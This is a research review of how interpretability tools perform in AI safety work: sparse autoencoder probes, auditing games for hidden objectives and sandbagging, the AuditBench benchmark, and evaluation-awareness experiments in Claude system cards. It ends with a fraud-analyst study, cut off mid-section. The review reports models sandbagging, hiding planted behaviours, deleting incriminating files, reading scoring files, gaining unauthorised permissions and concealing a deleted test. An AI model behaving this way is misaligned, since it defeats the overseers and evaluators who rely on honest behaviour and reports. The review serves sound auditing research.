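Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found that neither sparse autoencoder (SAE) features nor linear probes were dependable. They looked inside Gemma 2 for signals of whether a question could be answered from the information given. On the reading-comprehension questions used for training, the best single SAE features were about 80% accurate and a linear probe about 90%. On other kinds of question, both were erratic. At one layer, both worked well on equations with missing values, but the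 features did badly on yes/no questions and the linear probe did badly on questions about celebrities.

Better features existed for some of these tasks, but searching on the original questions did not find them. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single feature on the new ones. An SAE may therefore contain a feature that transfers well, but a developer may have no way to find it without labelled examples from the new setting.

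Goodfire offers four possible reasons for its different result:

The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies. But Heindrich and colleagues also tested a large shift, from reading comprehension to equations, and saw no consistent advantage for SAE features. A larger shift also can't explain why, in Goodfire's own tests, the SAE-based probes were already ahead on multilingual data of the kind used for training and were more robust to wrong training labels.

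The smaller size of Goodfire's main SAE may help explain its results. It has 8 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, compared with about 32 times as many in most earlier SAEs. A larger SAE may split one concept into many narrow features, which could make a probe trained on little data less general. Kantamneni and colleagues found that size made little difference under ordinary conditions, but they tested changed inputs with only one size, a large one. Goodfire's SAE for Japanese had the larger ratio of 32, and its probes still beat raw activations on data similar to the training data. That comparison used a slightly different model and SAE design, so it weakens this explanation without ruling it out.

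One possible explanation is that the Rakuten detectors judged each token, while most earlier studies classified whole prompts. An email address is a short, recognisable string, so an SAE could easily have a feature for it, but whether a question is answerable depends on how its parts relate to one another. This explanation is plausible and fits the erratic results of Heindrich and colleagues, but no experiment has tested it on its own. A simple test would be to use the Rakuten data to predict only whether a message contains personal data anywhere.

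**Japanese text.** On English data alone, Goodfire's SAE-based probes did not beat probes on raw activations, which supports the idea that language matters. Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language of three datasets and still found no general advantage for SAE probes, so Goodfire's description of earlier studies as English-only is not quite right. A more specific explanation is that Goodfire's main SAE, trained partly on ordinary Japanese text, may have learned useful features that a probe on raw activations could not learn from the synthetic messages alone.

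The comparison methods may also have been too weak. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall repeatedly seeing an apparent advantage for SAEs that disappeared once they found a stronger alternative. Goodfire tried several classifiers on the raw activations and tuned its attention probes extensively, but the fine-tuned DeBERTa model transferred well to Rakuten's data without an SAE.

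It is also doubtful that SAEs usually recover the concepts a model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, in a test where the true features were known, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. A detector can still work well if the SAE recovered the few features it needs. That may well have happened for personal data in short messages, but this gives a developer little reason to expect the same for cyberattacks or deception.

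## Auditing tools in the hands of an investigating agent

Someone auditing a model for hidden flaws has to work out what the flaws are and may not know whether there are any, whereas a detector for cyberattacks or personal data looks for something its developers have already defined. Researchers test auditing tools with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have some unwanted behaviour and another team, which hasn't been told what it is, tries to find it. As with planted circuits, the researchers who set up the test know the right answer in advance.

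### Games with human auditors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Three of the four teams investigating the model had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included SAE features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only chat with the model and didn't find it. The game can't show how much access to the weights mattered, because the successful teams also had the training data.

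*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable result. A red team produced five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign. The red team could also give any model distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running deception probes. They flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so they classified one model out of five correctly. The probes indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the distracting habits also triggered them. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two out of five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer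 restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

All the teams in the first game investigated a model with a hidden objective, so the game did not test whether they would have cleared a benign one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included benign models as well as saboteurs. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which made them easier to catch.

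Auditing games with people are slow, and nobody can replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic researchers began using AI agents as auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### How AuditBench works

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an agent to compare auditing tools on 56 models fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

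The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Transcripts.** They instructed another model to act out the behaviour and trained the target on 6,000 of its conversations. Half of these began with ordinary user messages.
- **Synthetic documents.** They trained the target on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that has the behaviour. During the audit, a system prompt tells the target that it is PRISM-4.

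Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked. Before further training, the transcript models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document models on about 51%. The researchers reduced these rates with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on replies that omit any admission, or KTO, which also uses confessions as examples of replies to avoid. KTO made the models less likely to confess than SFT did. Combining the two ways of planting each behaviour with the two ways of discouraging confession gives four versions of it.

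The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in each condition it gets one additional tool. It ends each run by submitting up to ten guesses, and the run succeeds if a judge model decides that any of them matches the planted behaviour. Each tool has 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

This scoring is generous, since an agent can be wrong nine times and still succeed. The benchmark also includes no benign models, so it does not measure false alarms. An agent could have a 50% success rate here and still make the kind of mistakes that caused Taylor and colleagues' auditors to lose their game.

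Because of a bug in the first version of the benchmark, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs presented a user's message as the reply to imitate, so some models wrote imaginary user messages after their own answers. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rates below come from the corrected version and differ slightly from those first published.

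### Which tools helped

| Tool added to chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target continues a reply that someone else has started | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
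| Honesty steering | The agent sees replies written with the target's activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and runs them all on the target. When the agent wrote the inputs itself, the same three methods did no better than chat alone (34.5% to 35.0%).

All of the tools above except honesty steering are black-box. The other white-box tools were a second kind of steering, SAE features, the logit lens (which converts activations at an intermediate layer into predictions of the next token) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

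| Behaviour planted with | Trained against confession with | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | SFT | Less than one percentage point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Averaged over all four groups, the white-box tools' effect on success is close to zero. Much of this is due to honesty steering, which lowered success by 13 points overall. Judging from the published figures, the other four white-box tools raised it by about three points on average. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering were the best of these four. SAE features and the logit lens helped little on any group.

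The best black-box tool has a similar weakness. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on document models trained with SFT and 82.6% on those trained with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the transcript models. Asking a model to continue plain text works well when the model learned the behaviour from plain text, but it may not work when the model acquired the flaw in some other way. On the hardest group, transcript models trained with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none raised success by more than 2.1 points.

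### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They applied it to every target and asked a judge model, which knew the planted behaviour, whether individual outputs were strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools that produced good evidence in this test did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and propose three causes.

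Agents may underuse a good tool. In two thirds of runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. Agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document models. When agents used prefilling, they often started the target's reply with words it would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract an agent from work it would otherwise do well. Under honesty steering, models often admit to misbehaviour they don't engage in, and the agent then investigates it. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent the target about a third as many messages as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their messages to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never considered. On document models trained with SFT, the success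 rate was 5 points lower with Petri and 11 points lower with honesty steering than with chat alone.

Finally, the agent may have the evidence and still not think of the right explanation. One behaviour was writing code that passes a problem's tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE tool found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is clearly relevant to someone who already knows the behaviour. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the hardcoding.

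This last cause comes partly from how researchers measure a tool. A judge who knows the answer only has to recognise evidence, whereas an investigator has to form the hypothesis, so some gap would appear even with a perfect agent. High scores in tests without an agent, including the automatic interpretability scores for SAE features, are therefore weak evidence of whether a tool will help in an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable model than Haiku might close some of the gap, but they did not test this in their main comparison.

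### Cases in which white-box tools worked

A tool that helps little on average can still make a large difference in one case. One AuditBench model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. On the document version trained with SFT, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could also see SAE features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. This gave the agent the topic it lacked, and it questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. Other tools provided the topic more reliably. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion in 15 each.

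A bad result may also reflect a poor version of a tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new honesty-steering tool that derives the honesty direction from different examples and changes how steering is applied. On AuditBench's document models, an agent with this tool found about 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with about 35% to 39% with the original tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The new tool's results roughly equal those of scaffolded text completion. The reported test covers only document models, so it does not show whether the improvement extends to the transcript models, on which nearly everything else failed.

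A white-box tool's apparent success can also be misleading if asking the model a good question would have revealed the same thing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed 720 small models to test whether tools reveal more than questioning does. Each model is given ten facts and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of those facts. The researchers trained some models to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An auditing system saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

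When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were false or absent, gradient-based feature attribution improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that this was because the tools' output mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values, rather than which facts the model used. For example, a feature for horsepower may be active simply because the prompt mentions horsepower. Underuse of the tools can't explain the failure, because the system received their output automatically.

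### Traces left by planting a behaviour

All these games assume that finding a planted flaw is similar to finding one that arose in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a reason to doubt this. They ran models on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens:

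δⱼ = mean(h_after,ⱼ − h_before,ⱼ)

where h is the activation at token j. The passages had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, so one might expect δ to contain little information about it. But when the researchers converted δ into words, those for a model trained on false facts about baking included "culinary". Adding δ to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated request made it write about cakes.

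An agent given these traces audited 33 models with planted behaviours and identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. The best agent with chat alone managed 39%, although it could send each model 50 prompts and the agent with the traces could send only 5. The agents with chat alone rarely got the details right, reaching a score of 4 out of 5 on 1% of models, compared with 30% for the agent with the traces.

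Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with its value from before fine-tuning. Three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

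Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace, so a flaw acquired that way would probably be harder to find. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the training being investigated, though an early copy may be enough. On five planted false facts, the agent did about as well when it used the raw model, from before chat training, for comparison.

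AuditBench's white-box tools did not compare the target model with its original version, so the benchmark may understate what a developer with both versions could do. But its models come from narrow fine-tuning, which Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge may make them easier to audit than models with naturally acquired flaws.

### Planting more realistic flaws

To reduce the traces, Minder and colleagues propose mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones greatly reduced them. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. However, the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, and a weaker behaviour is harder to find.

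In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by adjusting training so that different versions of a model showed the planted behaviour about equally often. They planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models using seven training methods. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the habit substantially harder to identify in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. Mixing in unrelated data is therefore a less dependable remedy than the earlier experiments suggested.

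The training method strongly affected how easily the tools could identify a habit, even though the behaviour was equally strong. Habits were often hardest to identify when the researchers worked them into the model's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards. Distillation, in which a fresh model learns a habit only from the ordinary replies of a model that already has it, also made habits hard to identify. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in distilled models and 41.1% in those trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that artificial training data leaves a stylistic signature that a distilled model doesn't inherit. Which training methods hid a habit best often changed with the habit, the tool and the underlying model, so a tool's score on one planted flaw is poor evidence even about the same flaw planted differently.

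Planting a behaviour can also cause unintended changes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) examined four AuditBench behaviours and found that models trained in the usual way came to believe in organisations invented for the training documents and more often treated well-known fictional entities as real. Grafting, which applies the first stage of training to an earlier, pre-trained checkpoint and carries the result over to the chat model, reduced belief in the invented entities by 30 to 46 percentage points.

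Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a useful test model should keep its general abilities and write and process text much like the original. Some of the Pando models fall short of this because they had learned to answer with a single word and lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO, a preference-based method, which restored much of this ability. The logit lens became more useful on the models whose general abilities improved most. Damage from training may therefore have contributed to the logit lens's poor results on Pando, so an unrealistic test model can make a tool look worse as well as better.

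They also recommend moving a finished model part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

where W stands for the model's weights and q for the share of the trained change that remains. In a medical model that they had trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and it became too weak only at 0.6 or below. Accuracy on other medical questions and the naturalness of the model's reasoning recovered as q fell. They advise against routinely mixing in chat data, because it changed the style of the model's reasoning in all six of their comparisons.

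Wang and colleagues audited 163 versions of medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Biases were not consistently easier or harder to find in models that stayed closer to the original. Among models with a racial bias, a refined version of the logit lens revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40).

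## Interpretability evidence in safety assessments of frontier models

In an auditing game, the team that planted the flaw can check the auditors' answer. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has no known answer to check against, because nobody knows which flaws the model picked up in training. Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) includes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before its release.

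The audit came to focus on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not it mentions this.

### How recognising a test distorts the result

According to Anthropic, models rarely do anything harmful after remarking that a scenario looks like a test. A good score may therefore depend on how easy the test was to recognise. The rate of misbehaviour in testing is

P(misbehaviour) = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀

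where a is the share of tests the model recognises, m₁ is its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and m₀ is its rate in the others. Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in 2 of the other 20. Its overall rate is 2%, although in similar situations that it takes to be real the rate is 10%.

A developer can discard the runs in which the model mentions a test. If the model mentions it in all 80 runs where it recognised the test, the estimate from the remaining 20 runs is correct, at 2/20 = 10%. If it mentions the test in only 50 of those 80, the remaining 50 runs include 30 in which it recognised the test without saying so, and the estimate is 2/50 = 4%. White-box methods might help with those 30 runs, either by identifying them or by making the model behave as if it had not recognised the test.

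### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic trained an SAE on a middle layer of Sonnet 4.5 and used it to compare an early version of the assistant with the final one. The feature that grew most on honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct, was one staff had labelled "fake or suspicious content". Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also grew on some of the tests. Features changed little on ordinary documents.

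The researchers then chose 14 directions in the activations that might represent recognition of a test. Ten were SAE features, including these four. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting the activations for one from those for the other. To suppress a direction v, they changed the activation h at every token:

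h′ = h − αv

They adjusted the strength α by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that didn't make the model incoherent.

In one honeypot, the model works for a company and has been sharing the company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model can delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused. When the researchers suppressed a direction that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

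| Test | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with suppression | The older Claude Sonnet 4, normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

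In automated audits, where another model invents scenarios and questions the target, suppression also led to more misconduct. Most of the misconduct was compliance with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and the model did not begin to pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounts for only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models, since Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than they did even with suppression.

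The honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. Sonnet 4.5 might therefore behave well on them because it had learned how to respond to such scenarios, and its good behaviour would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves in unfamiliar ones.

### What else could explain the misconduct

Suppressing ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so disrupting the model is not enough by itself to cause them. The control is imperfect because a change of the same size may disrupt the model more along a direction it uses heavily than along a random one.

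It is also unclear what the features represent. The feature for fake or suspicious content also makes the model more likely to write words such as "fraud". In a scenario about deleting incriminating files, the model might use this feature to recognise wrongdoing rather than a test. Suppressing it would then cause misconduct in real situations too, and the experiment would provide little evidence about evaluation awareness.

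Anthropic considers a related possibility, that the directions mix recognition of a test with ethical behaviour. It thinks this is unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features seem to be about ethics. This argument is good for the prompts about fictional and real scenarios, which had one of the strongest effects in the automated audits, but weaker for a feature linked to fraud.

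If these features affect behaviour without any intervention, they should help to predict it. Anthropic ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. Among the runs with no mention of a test, the features separated misaligned from aligned responses only slightly better than chance. Recognising a test may have some effect on behaviour without intervention, but these features explain little of the variation between runs.

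Suppression could also make the estimate of misconduct in real use too low if it leaves some recognition intact, or too high if it impairs the model's reasoning. The model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for this kind of misconduct. Anthropic suggests impaired reasoning as one explanation.

Researchers can test whether suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested works by trying it on a model whose normal behaviour they already know. They train the model to behave differently when it sees signs of a test, then leave those signs in place and see whether suppression restores its normal behaviour. They can't check the method this way on Claude, because nobody knows how Claude behaves when it sees no signs of a test.

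### Silent recognition in Claude Mythos Preview

For Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic tried to measure how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it. The main tool was an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to turn a single activation into a short description. It is closely related to the activation oracles in AuditBench. The researchers applied it just before each of the model's replies, and a judge model looked for descriptions such as "safety evaluation context".

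They first removed scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. In the remaining automated audits, 83.0% of replies showed no recognition of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed recognition, mostly silent. At least one reply showed silent recognition in 28.7% of conversations, which is probably the source of the figure of about 29% in *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of research on the subject.

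For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 replies from employees' use of the coding tool Claude Code. Seven (0.3%) showed silent recognition, and none mentioned a test. This is a useful control because it comes from real work, but the two sets of conversations differ in subject. In one audit, a user asks the model to buy weapons-grade uranium from an online black market. Conversations this dramatic might lead the verbaliser to write about safety tests even when the model has not recognised one. Anthropic accepts that the rate could be higher in real conversations with higher stakes.

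The researchers also built a probe from prompts that did or didn't describe a situation as a test. The probe was noisy and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's results, so at least one of the two tools must measure test recognition poorly. Anthropic illustrates silent recognition with four conversations that both tools flagged, but four cases of agreement don't show how accurate the 7.6% figure is.

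Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on an early version of the model, using three directions built from contrasting prompts. Cooperation with misuse increased most. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were small, and overall misconduct remained below that of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that evoked the most silent recognition of being tested and the others. Both results suggest that recognising tests had a limited effect on Mythos Preview's scores.

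Anthropic reports that the internal representations of the later Claude Sonnet 5 appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. In the equation above, a is now high, and the reassurance depends on m₁ being close to m₀. As a rises, discarding the runs in which the model recognises a test leaves fewer runs, so estimates of m₀ depend more on suppressing evaluation awareness or on more realistic tests.

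### Features linked to breaking rules

Anthropic also used the model's internal activations to look for misconduct during Mythos Preview's training. A monitor checked SAE features linked to concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts on which a feature was unusually active. Another Claude model grouped these transcripts, and the researchers removed groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. They then read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts. In one, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer for the files used to score its work.

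This is a modest use of interpretability, because a person reads the transcript before drawing a conclusion. But Anthropic gives no error rates for the monitor and does not compare it with a language model that reads only the text. This comparison matters because some of the most serious cases were visible in the text. In one, an early version of the model gained permissions it wasn't supposed to have and called its method "sneaky". In another, it accidentally saw the answer to a task, used it, and wrote in its reasoning that its confidence interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

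In another case, the model's internals seemed to reveal something it had not written. A user told the model to fix five failing tests without changing the test files. The model's fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its report. The verbaliser produced phrases about the risk of a penalty for the deletion, and reasoning about a grader appeared on roughly 10% of tokens. The SAE had no feature for a grader.

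Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here because the signal appears so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. But repeated readings of one transcript are not independent evidence. The model's instructions already stated that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so the verbaliser may have been picking up that mention of a reward. *Pando* found a similar problem with other white-box tools. The deletion is misconduct either way, but what the model was thinking is disputed, and Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected what the model did.

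A steering experiment shows that a feature's name can be misleading. The model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code, so it searched the computer's memory for them. A feature named "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Strengthening and weakening the feature both made the search less common, although the name suggests that strengthening it would encourage the search. The model carried on by ordinary means when the feature was weakened, and when it was strengthened, the model more often refused to continue because the task was unsafe.

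Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is objectionable. If so, a feature of this kind could be active before either misconduct or a refusal. This also complicates claims such as Anthropic's conclusion that the later Claude Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive. The model's internals may show that it represents the danger, but this doesn't explain why it goes ahead.

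### What the internals added to behavioural evidence

Sonnet 4.5's growing tendency to recognise tests was also visible in its output. Anthropic used a method called logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between a new model and an old one. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The amplified score is

amplified = new + α(new − old)

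If a token scores 3 in the new model and 2 in the old one, its amplified score at α = 1 is 4. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, amplification made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario it normally treated as real. The method needs access to both models' scores but not their activations.

| Claim | Evidence that doesn't use activations | Outside check reported alongside it |
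|---|---|---|
| Recognition of tests became more prominent during Sonnet 4.5's training | More mentions of tests, and amplification | A related test by the UK AI Security Institute |
| Recognition explains part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour | Misconduct is rare when the model mentions a test | None |
| Mythos Preview sometimes recognises tests silently | None | None |
| Mythos Preview represents some of its actions as breaking rules | Its own words, in some cases | None |

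The outside check only partly supports the first claim. The UK institute found that Sonnet 4.5 was not notably better than earlier models at recognising tests when asked. To reconcile this with its own results, Anthropic proposes that the model could recognise tests from early on and that training made the recognition more prominent. This is plausible, but the institute's finding is also consistent with the features tracking something other than tests.

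Evidence from model internals contributed most to the second and third claims, which are the hardest to verify. Counting a model's mentions of a test can't reveal when it recognises one without saying so, and a correlation between mentions and good behaviour doesn't show that one causes the other. Suppression experiments provide causal evidence, with the uncertainties described above. No card can show whether its claims held up after release, because it is published with the model. The later suppression experiments repeated the method on new models, so they didn't check the conclusions about the earlier ones.

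Outside testers have been involved in more recent releases, but they did not necessarily check the company's interpretability claims. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 through its API for ten business days before release. It studied how far the model might speed up AI research, and its summary does not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the automated behavioural audit as the company's most comprehensive alignment test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

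Interpretability also has a limited place in the wider safety argument. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic supports its claim that a model could not undermine its own alignment assessment with "exploratory" interpretability work, tests of the model's ability to commit sabotage, and exercises with model organisms. An error in the interpretability work would therefore weaken the claim without removing all of its support.

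However, these sources of evidence may not be independent. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another of the company's assessments, points out that most of the evaluators come from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The objection also applies to Mythos Preview, because the activation verbaliser was an earlier version of the model it described.

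The case for examining a model's internals is that behavioural tests could miss a model that deliberately behaves well in them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this argument but say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of the field. The evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this assessment. Anthropic found no deception or secrecy features among those that grew during the model's training, but it described the experiments as "far from airtight" and did not treat the result as ruling out strategic deception.

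When it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

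## Feature explanations shown to professional fraud analysts

An online shop whose analysts review orders for fraud later learns which decisions were right, unlike a developer deciding whether to release a model. Researchers can therefore show the analysts explanations for only some orders and measure whether their decisions improve. Two studies with four researchers in common did this with the same merchant and the same three professional analysts, but reached different conclusions.

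### The 2021 experiment

The merchant's fraud model, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves most orders that score below 500 and declines most that score above 617. Analysts review the orders in between, using details such as the addresses, items, device and card history.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used 1,300 of these uncertain orders, about half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the data about each order, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

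The explanations came from three feature attribution methods. LIME makes many altered copies of an order and fits a simple model to the scores they receive. TreeSHAP divides the score among the features using a rule from game theory, and TreeInterpreter follows the order's path through each decision tree. The methods often picked out different features for the same order. On average, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their features, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%.

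| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Time per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy. Jesus and colleagues concluded that all three methods improved accuracy over the score alone, although their tests did not find the gain statistically significant. The later study describes the gain as significant, which overstates the contrast between the two experiments.

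The samples also differed slightly in how much fraud they contained. The reported rates imply that 46% of the orders were fraudulent when analysts saw data alone, and 53% when they also saw the score. Because analysts approved most orders, they made more mistakes on samples with more fraud. With equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate orders, accuracy would have been 60.1% with data alone, 52.7% with the score, and 56.4% to 59.5% with explanations.

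### Percent dollar regret

Accuracy gives a $20 order the same weight as a $2,000 one, and a missed fraud the same weight as a lost sale. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of the possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes cost the merchant:

PDR = (Σ_declined (β + δλ)v + Σ_missed αv) / Σ_legitimate (1 + λ)v

Here v is the value of an order. The first sum covers legitimate orders that the analysts declined, the second covers frauds they approved, and the third covers all legitimate orders. The researchers chose the other values from the merchant's data and conversations with the analysts:

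- λ = 3 is a customer's expected future spending, as a multiple of the current order.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that declining a legitimate order loses the sale. The customer may instead pay another way.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that it loses the customer's future spending.
- α = 3 is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the order. It includes the refund, the lost goods, possible penalties from card processors and the risk of attracting more fraud.

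| A $100 order | Result if approved | Result if declined | Cost of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | $400 | $320 | $80 |
| Fraudulent | −$300 | $0 | $300 |

The $320 is half of the current $100 plus 90% of the future $300. Suppose an analyst reviews ten $100 orders, one of them fraudulent, and approves the fraud and declines one legitimate order. The analyst's accuracy is 80%. The mistakes cost $380 out of a possible $3,600, so the PDR is 10.6%. Approving the fraud accounts for nearly four fifths of that loss.

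### The 2022 experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues also brought the task closer to the analysts' job. They used the real fraud rate among reviewed orders, 15%, and let the analysts escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague. They assumed the senior colleague always decided correctly, and added 600 seconds to the decision time per escalation. Every condition had 500 orders, compared with 200 or 300 before.

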